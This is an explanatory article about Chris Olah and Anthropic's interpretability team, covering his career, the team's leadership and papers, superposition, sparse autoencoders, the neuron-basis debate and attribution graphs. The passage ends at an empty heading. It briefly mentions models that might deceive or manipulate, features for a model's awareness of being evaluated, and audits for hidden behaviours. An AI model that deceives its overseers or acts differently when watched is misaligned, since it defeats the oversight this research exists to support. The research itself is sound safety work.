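# Chris Olah and the leadership of Anthropic's interpretability team

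## Who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and how did Chris Olah come to do it?

Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, is the research lead of the company's interpretability team. He sets the team's scientific direction, while other people manage its staff. The team tries to explain how large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, arrive at their output. Its main approach has been mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computation. Olah worked on the same problem at Google and OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

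The problem exists because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, until the output is good enough. The weights come with no explanation. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to finding a program on the internet that could do things no human programmer knew how to code. He thought everyone would rush to take it apart.

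### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for each piece of input. The numbers a network produces internally while processing an input are called its activations. In the simplest case, a neuron's output tracks one recognisable thing. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI gave a well-known example in *Zoom In*, a March 2020 article about InceptionV1, a Google network that classifies photographs. Some neurons in InceptionV1 output a high number when the picture contains a wheel, and others do so for car windows. A later neuron has positive connections to the window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and the wheel detectors in the lower part, and negative connections for the opposite arrangement. It therefore responds to windows above wheels, which in practice means cars.

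A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, such as a wheel or a car. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one computation. For example, wheel detectors, window detectors, a car detector and the weights between them make up a circuit. Anyone can check this explanation, because if it is right, particular weights have to be positive and others negative. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had understood some parts of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, which he rightly called a very high standard.

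Features in language models represent much more than physical objects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper the team published in July 2026, mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for desperation and for a model's awareness that someone is evaluating it. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see what changes. This technique, called steering, helps separate features that cause a behaviour from features that merely accompany it. Steering works poorly with some features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), three team members reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

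### From Google Brain to OpenAI

Olah grew up in Toronto and studied mathematics at the University of Toronto for about a year before dropping out. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant that the investor Peter Thiel set up for young people who want to pursue something other than a degree. According to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist there.

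At Google, Olah worked on ways to visualize the inside of neural networks. He was the second author of the 2015 announcement of DeepDream, a program that makes hallucinatory pictures by exaggerating whatever a network detects in an image. A related technique, feature visualization, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's output, until the image shows what that neuron responds to. The image doesn't show whether the neuron mattered to any particular answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah and his co-authors published in 2018, therefore combined these images with estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to a classification.

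He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and led its interpretability team, known as Clarity. Much of the team's work appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had co-founded to promote clear explanation of technical research. The Circuits thread, a series of articles that began with *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Based on this work, Olah made the bold claim that networks with different designs and training data tend to form the same features, and even the same circuits. He called this universality. Some of the simpler features and circuits also match what neuroscientists have found in animals and people. If universality holds, explaining one network is far more useful, because parts of the explanation apply to others.

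The team's other major project studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and found what the researchers called multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Olah compared these neurons to a famous result in neuroscience, in which single cells in human patients responded to both the actress Halle Berry's picture and her name.

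This work was still a long way from explaining a large language model. In 2021 Olah put the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The biggest language models then had hundreds of billions, a few million times as many. He was still optimistic, arguing that circuits contain recurring motifs and that recognising a motif can simplify the job by an order of magnitude. He thought researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to tissues or organs, that they could study without going through every neuron. And if the stakes were high enough, he thought society might pay for a great deal of human labour to audit a model.

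A second difficulty, that many neurons in InceptionV1 made no obvious sense, has shaped much of the later work at Anthropic. One neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on Circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks this was a misreading. In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames design flaws in InceptionV1's later layers, made worse by the weak tools of the time. He tested a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. He offers his explanation as a working hypothesis, and extending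 it to language models takes a separate argument. If he is right about those too, the field gave up on reading neurons directly too early.

### Leaving for Anthropic

The dates of Olah's career differ a little between accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives him three years at Google Brain, while the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast gave him four. The short biography on Olah's website lists his employers without dates. He probably left OpenAI in December 2020. The podcast host said in 2021 that Olah had led OpenAI's team until the previous December, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also has him leaving in 2020. The article on multimodal neurons came out in March 2021, which can make it seem that he was still there.

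Olah left OpenAI with a group of colleagues who were worried about AI safety, including Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gave seven founders, including Olah, control of most shareholder votes, but left out Ben Mann, another early member of the group. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder.

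Olah had ambitious hopes for his work at the new company, but he also had fallback goals. In the best case, he told 80,000 Hours, researchers would understand a powerful AI system so completely that they could be confident it was not deceiving anyone. Failing that, they might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative at a given moment. If that also proved too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again and give society an idea of how common such problems were. The more modest goals matter because they would make interpretability useful for safety well before anyone could explain a whole model. Amodei has since made his own case for the research in a public essay.

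### What the research lead decides, and what managers decide

Anthropic's job advertisements give the clearest public account of how the team divides its leadership. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, which was online in April 2024, Anthropic described three subteams and proposed to pair technical leads with team managers. A subteam needs research, engineering, project management and people management, which Anthropic thought was too much for one person to lead sustainably in a larger team. By default, the manager would handle people and projects, including careers, performance, hiring, and relations within and between teams. The manager would work with a Technical Research Lead to set priorities and turn the agenda into practical work, but would not be primarily responsible for the research direction. Anthropic added that other ways of splitting the job had also worked.

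A later advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, was online in January 2026 and refers to "our research lead, Chris Olah". It keeps the same basic arrangement but gives the manager slightly more say. The manager is to work with a research lead on direction as well as planning and hiring, turn research ideas into concrete goals, and oversee their execution. The research lead is an individual contributor, an employee who does research rather than supervising staff.

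So Olah's title does not mean that everyone on the team reports to him or that he alone has scientific authority. The 2024 advertisement implies that each subteam has a technical lead, but Anthropic named none of them, and neither advertisement identifies the managers. The advertisements also describe how Anthropic meant the jobs to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

### Who led which papers

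The team's publications give a better idea of who led each project. In 2021 and 2022, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson led studies of small language models and of superposition. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton then led the papers that made the team known outside the field. These used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson were prominent in the work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. Wes Gurnee led a paper on how a model keeps track of the length of a line of text, and Lindsey was the sole author of one on whether models can report their own internal states. The main papers of 2026 include *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) and the workspace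 paper of July. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) lists the workspace paper's first three authors as Gurnee, Sofroniew and Lindsey.

| Date | Paper | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Elhage, Nanda, Olsson |
| March 2022 | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | Olsson, Elhage, Nanda |
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Elhage, Hume, Olsson |
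| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Bricken, Templeton, Batson |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Templeton, Conerly |
| March 2025 | *Circuit Tracing* | Ameisen, Lindsey; Batson last |
| March 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Lindsey, Gurnee; Batson last |
| October 2025 | *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* | Gurnee, Ameisen; Batson last |
| October 2025 | *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Lindsey |
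| April 2026 | *Emotion Concepts and their Function* | Sofroniew, Kauvar; Lindsey last |
| July 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* | Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey |

Olah is not the first author of any of these papers. Through 2023 he was listed last, a position that in many sciences goes to the senior researcher behind a project. Since 2024 he has usually been second to last, and the last author has been Tom Henighan, then Batson, then Lindsey. The emotion paper also marks five people as core research contributors. They include Lindsey, who handles correspondence, but not Olah. Author order is weak evidence about who decides what, but the pattern fits a research lead who sets a broad agenda and leaves individual projects to others.

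Lindsey's prominence has raised the question of whether he now leads the team. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), two outside neuroscientists' commentary on the workspace paper, was based on several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in May and June. On 3 December 2026 he signed the team's statement of its new priorities, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which announced a turn towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

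Signing a statement doesn't show that someone was appointed to a role, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez called Olah the interpretability research lead on 3 June 2026, and there appears to be no public report that he has given up the role since. Anthropic's page about the team listed no leader as of November. Olah is most likely still research lead, and Lindsey has probably become one of the main people running the research, but the last explicit confirmation of Olah's title is six months old.

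### The Vatican remarks

Olah's most prominent public appearance was on 25 May 2026, when he spoke at the Vatican beside Pope Leo XIV at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on artificial intelligence. He was an odd choice because he had been an atheist since the age of 15 and was an executive of one of the companies under discussion. A Vatican official acknowledged to the National Catholic Reporter, in *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*, that the invitation was unusual.

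In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), his main point was that good intentions do not remove the incentives acting on AI companies. He said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, is under pressure to make money, stay at the forefront of research and respond to geopolitics, and that its people are also subject to pride and ambition. He argued that the industry therefore needs critics who are not subject to these influences, and named religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reported that no leader of a major AI firm had made this argument on so large a stage before.

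He asked the Church for help with three questions. The first was how to share the gains from AI with poor countries if it displaces human labour on a large scale. He said no mechanism exists for this. The second was what a flourishing human life would look like among widespread AI models. The third came from his own research, in which his team keeps finding things inside models that he called "mysterious, even unsettling", including evidence of introspection and internal states that function like joy, fear or grief. He said he did not know what they meant. Experiments in the introspection and emotion papers, published in the preceding months, backed his claim, but they concern what the states do in the model and do not settle whether it feels anything.

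The warning about incentives applies to Olah himself. By late October the seven co-founders held nearly equal stakes worth about $14 billion each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Anthropic also presented the speech as part of its effort to widen the conversation about AI, and about a week later it confidentially filed to go public. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Olah deserves credit for including his own company in it. But in the speech he did not promise outside critics access to Anthropic's models or any power over its decisions. Access matters for interpretability because anyone who wants to check the team's findings on Claude needs Claude's internal activations, which Anthropic controls.

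## How did the team find concepts inside a language model?

Even with access to a language model's activations, researchers find them hard to interpret because most neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars. Researchers therefore can't identify the concepts a model is using just by listing the neurons with high outputs on a sentence. Anthropic's team first tested the leading explanation, superposition, in very small networks, then developed the sparse autoencoder to get around it. They used this tool to find millions of features in a version of Claude. Other researchers have since shown that it misses a good deal, and Cammarata doubts that it was ever needed.

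### Why a network might store more concepts than it has neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to understand completely. They treated a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. With two neurons, every state of the network is a point on a plane and every feature is an arrow. Two arrows at right angles don't interfere, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that still works with a little interference can therefore store far more features than it has neurons.

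Their toy model squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the strength of each feature. Each column of the matrix W gives one feature's direction, and Wx is the compressed version of x. Multiplying Wx by Wᵀ measures how far it extends along each feature's direction. The bias b shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x, with more weight on the more important features.

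Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the model stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

If the pentagon's five arrows each have length 1, neighbouring features overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the overlap between neighbours. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get negative values, which ReLU turns into zero. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, though at reduced strength.

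When features 1 and 3 are both active, the output for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero. The output for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. Both active features are therefore lost, and an inactive one appears active. Neighbouring features don't cause this error (when features 1 and 2 are both active, the output for each is 1.0), but five of the ten possible pairs do.

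The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. That falls to 8% if each is active a tenth of the time. Concepts in language are probably much rarer, since very little text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example.

The experiment showed that superposition can happen, but the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later used the same kind of model with 1,000 features and found that networks tended to represent a feature almost fully or hardly at all, and were more likely to represent common features. Evidence from real language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined seven of them, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found features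 in superposition in the early layers but neurons that seemed dedicated to single features in the middle layers.

Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a computation may need to mix concepts that people would keep apart, or that a neuron may stand for a single concept the researchers don't recognise. This distinction became important in 2026.

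### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the right explanation, a model's features are still there, as overlapping directions, and the problem is to find the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to do this. They run the language model over a large amount of text and record its activations at one place inside it, which gives a long list of numbers, a, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder then processes each list in two steps:

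f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, the first line, uses the activations to compute a strength for each candidate feature. There are usually many more candidates than numbers in a. The decoder, the second line, approximates the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its strength. These directions, the columns of W_d, make up the dictionary, which is why the method is a form of dictionary learning.

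Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. In practice, researchers also keep the dictionary directions from growing, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the strengths without making the reconstruction worse. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. If it is too low, the autoencoder uses so many features at once that they explain little, and if it is too high, the reconstruction is poor. Researchers then look at the text on which each feature is most active and work out what it stands for.

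The loss doesn't measure whether the features are the ones the model really uses, and the pentagon shows how this can go wrong. Adding arrows 1 and 3 gives the same point as arrow 2 at strength 0.62. Even an autoencoder that had learned all five directions perfectly would get a lower loss by using arrow 2 alone, because the penalty would be 0.62λ instead of 2λ. If the model was really using arrows 1 and 3, that description would include one feature that isn't there and miss two that are. Such coincidences should be less severe in large models, which have far more dimensions, but a sparse description is still only a guess at the features the model uses.

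### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The team's first major test, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), used a one-layer language model with only 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' outputs and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Of these features, 168 were never active. The rest included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as text. A rater scored features and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

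Larger dictionaries tended to split features into more specific ones. For example, a single base64 feature became three, each for a different kind of encoded text. So there was no obviously correct number of features. Elhage and colleagues had preferred to define a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, but that definition didn't provide a number either.

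Even so, people thought a larger version might let them do almost anything, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, which highlights a feature for God in the small model.

In May 2024, the team applied the method at a larger scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million of its features in use.

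Many of the features were abstract. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version with the feature turned up, for about a day. Steering the model this way was a better test than reading examples, but it was an extreme intervention, far outside normal use.

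The paper reported several limitations. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The team thought that finding every feature with its current methods could take far more computing power than training Claude had. The sparsity penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, and one dictionary can't capture a feature spread across several layers. The team was still optimistic. In a July 2024 update on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, it argued that the remaining problems, unlike superposition, did not block progress on one another, so people could work on them in parallel.

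### How much the dictionaries miss

Researchers can test a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers means using several autoencoders at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

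Most papers had reported more flattering numbers. *Towards Monosemanticity*, for instance, reported that its main dictionary recovered 79% of what the neurons contributed to prediction, compared with deleting the neurons. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that this baseline makes the numbers misleadingly big. Neel Nanda, who runs interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the loss into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

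In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then made its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

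Chris Potts of Stanford University makes a similar criticism in *Methodological disaster zone*. He cites AxBench, a benchmark of methods for finding concepts in models and using them to steer the models, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

These results count against using autoencoders to catch known problems. But a probe needs labelled examples of its target and an autoencoder doesn't, so autoencoders could still be better for finding problems nobody has thought of. That makes false discoveries the more worrying weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead salmon.) They want researchers to test each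 explanation against explicit alternatives. The Golden Gate experiment was a partial check of this kind, for one feature out of millions.

Anthropic has kept using the method. In June 2026 it published a new variant by members of its Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers to work with the company's staff. The fellows described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

### The dispute over neurons

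Cammarata's essay of October 2026 disputes the reason for using autoencoders. Besides the retrained InceptionV1, he re-examined the example that he and Olah had used to introduce superposition in *Zoom In*. A car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, stored there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage.

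Cammarata's experiments with network size are more persuasive than the reinterpretations. If running out of neurons causes superposition, neurons in smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. He trained his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller versions had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image model. It found neurons a worse basis for explaining AlexNet than principal components, which are the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation. But Cammarata could also attribute that result to AlexNet's dated design.

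For language models, Cammarata offers an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job extends to related triggers during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Its triggers look arbitrary to someone who sees only the end of training. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

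His colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more formal study of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is more impressive than the 95% accuracy, since random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

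In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the first of these results extends, applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left one part of its model, the shared expert, untouched. With that part included, its method kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

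So a model could have neurons that are easy to interpret and still be very hard to explain. The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, which works out at about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, compared with fewer than 300 features per token in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison is rough, because the dictionary also loses far more information. Explaining one particular output may also take far fewer neurons than explaining the whole model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits without training a dictionary.

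Some of the best support for using neurons to interpret models has come from Anthropic's Fellows Program, not Olah's team. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that shows which concepts a model is poised to put into words. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

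In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

The 1% figure is consistent with neurons responding to more than one thing. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but its effect is the same each time, which makes it much easier to use in an explanation.

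In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind found much the same shortfall with autoencoders, though neurons, unlike autoencoders, need no training.

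Other specialists were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. These comments came before Goodfire's technical paper and the Fellows study, which address Potts's criticism better than Hilton's. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold for those companies' closed models, although some of the results probably do.

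Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Olah appears not to have replied publicly, even though the essay disowns an example that he and Cammarata published together.

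The two sides may disagree less than the essay's title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, implies. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not among the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If she is right, the 2023 dictionary, which the team trained on neurons, addressed a problem that is mostly absent from larger models. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet would still be useful even if neurons were legible, because the team trained them on the residual stream.

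## How does the team trace what a model is computing?

A dictionary of features shows which concepts are active inside a model, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. Olah's team has worked on this problem since 2021, when it began reverse-engineering very small language models from their weights. In 2025 it combined that approach with dictionary learning to produce attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single output of a commercial model. The graphs take a lot of work and often explain little. The team's main new methods of 2026 are coarser than the graphs and describe in words what a model is representing at a given moment.

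### Induction heads

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, alternates between two kinds of computation. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons discussed above, then process the information at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) left out the MLPs and studied models with at most two layers of attention. It split each head into two sets of weights that researchers can analyse separately. One determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them.

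In the two-layer models, this analysis revealed induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "green chair" and, later, "green" again. At "chair", a head in the first layer records that the previous token was "green". At the second "green", an induction head in the second layer uses that record to locate "chair" and makes "chair" more likely to come next. This works even if the phrase never appeared in the training data.

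*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and her colleagues argued that these heads might account for most of this ability. They had good causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational evidence for large models.

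### From a prompt to an attribution graph

MLPs remained the main obstacle because their neurons seemed hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, replaces the MLPs with a more readable component. It demonstrates the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already used transcoders to find circuits. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

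aₗ = σ(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder weights, and σ sets weak features to zero. Because a feature can write to many layers, one feature can represent a concept that persists through several of them, without a near-copy in each.

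Next, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the version with the largest transcoder chose the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. That is too low for it to stand in for the original. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. These additions force the output to match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

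The third step is to compute the graph, which connects active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. *Paper of the Day*, another summary, explains that fixing the attention patterns and the model's normalisation makes every effect of one feature on another linear. The 2021 paper had already used fixed attention patterns in this way. With both fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. In an invented example, a Texas feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the input of a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

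A full graph is too large to read, so in the fourth step the researchers prune the parts that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

Finally, the team changes some of the original model's features and checks whether its output changes as the graph predicts. This step matters most because the earlier steps describe the replacement model rather than the original.

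The companion paper's simplest example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut. To test the two-step path, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which it should not have done if it relied on the shortcut alone.

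In a test of rhyming, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". A model that produces one token at a time can therefore still prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

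### What the graphs omit

These examples are among the successes. The companion paper reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of what they missed is in the error terms, which affect the output but have no interpretation.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. In the induction example, a graph would show the model copying "chair" but leave out the step that makes induction work, which is matching the two "greens". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score comes from multiplying information at the later token by information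 at the earlier one, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

A harder problem is that a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. Since early features can write directly to late layers, a transcoder might represent a two-step computation as several one-step ones. Interventions can expose this, but only in the cases researchers test.

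Outsiders can try the method themselves, because Anthropic released code for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), where it said the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Anthropic itself later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals.

### Turning activations into text

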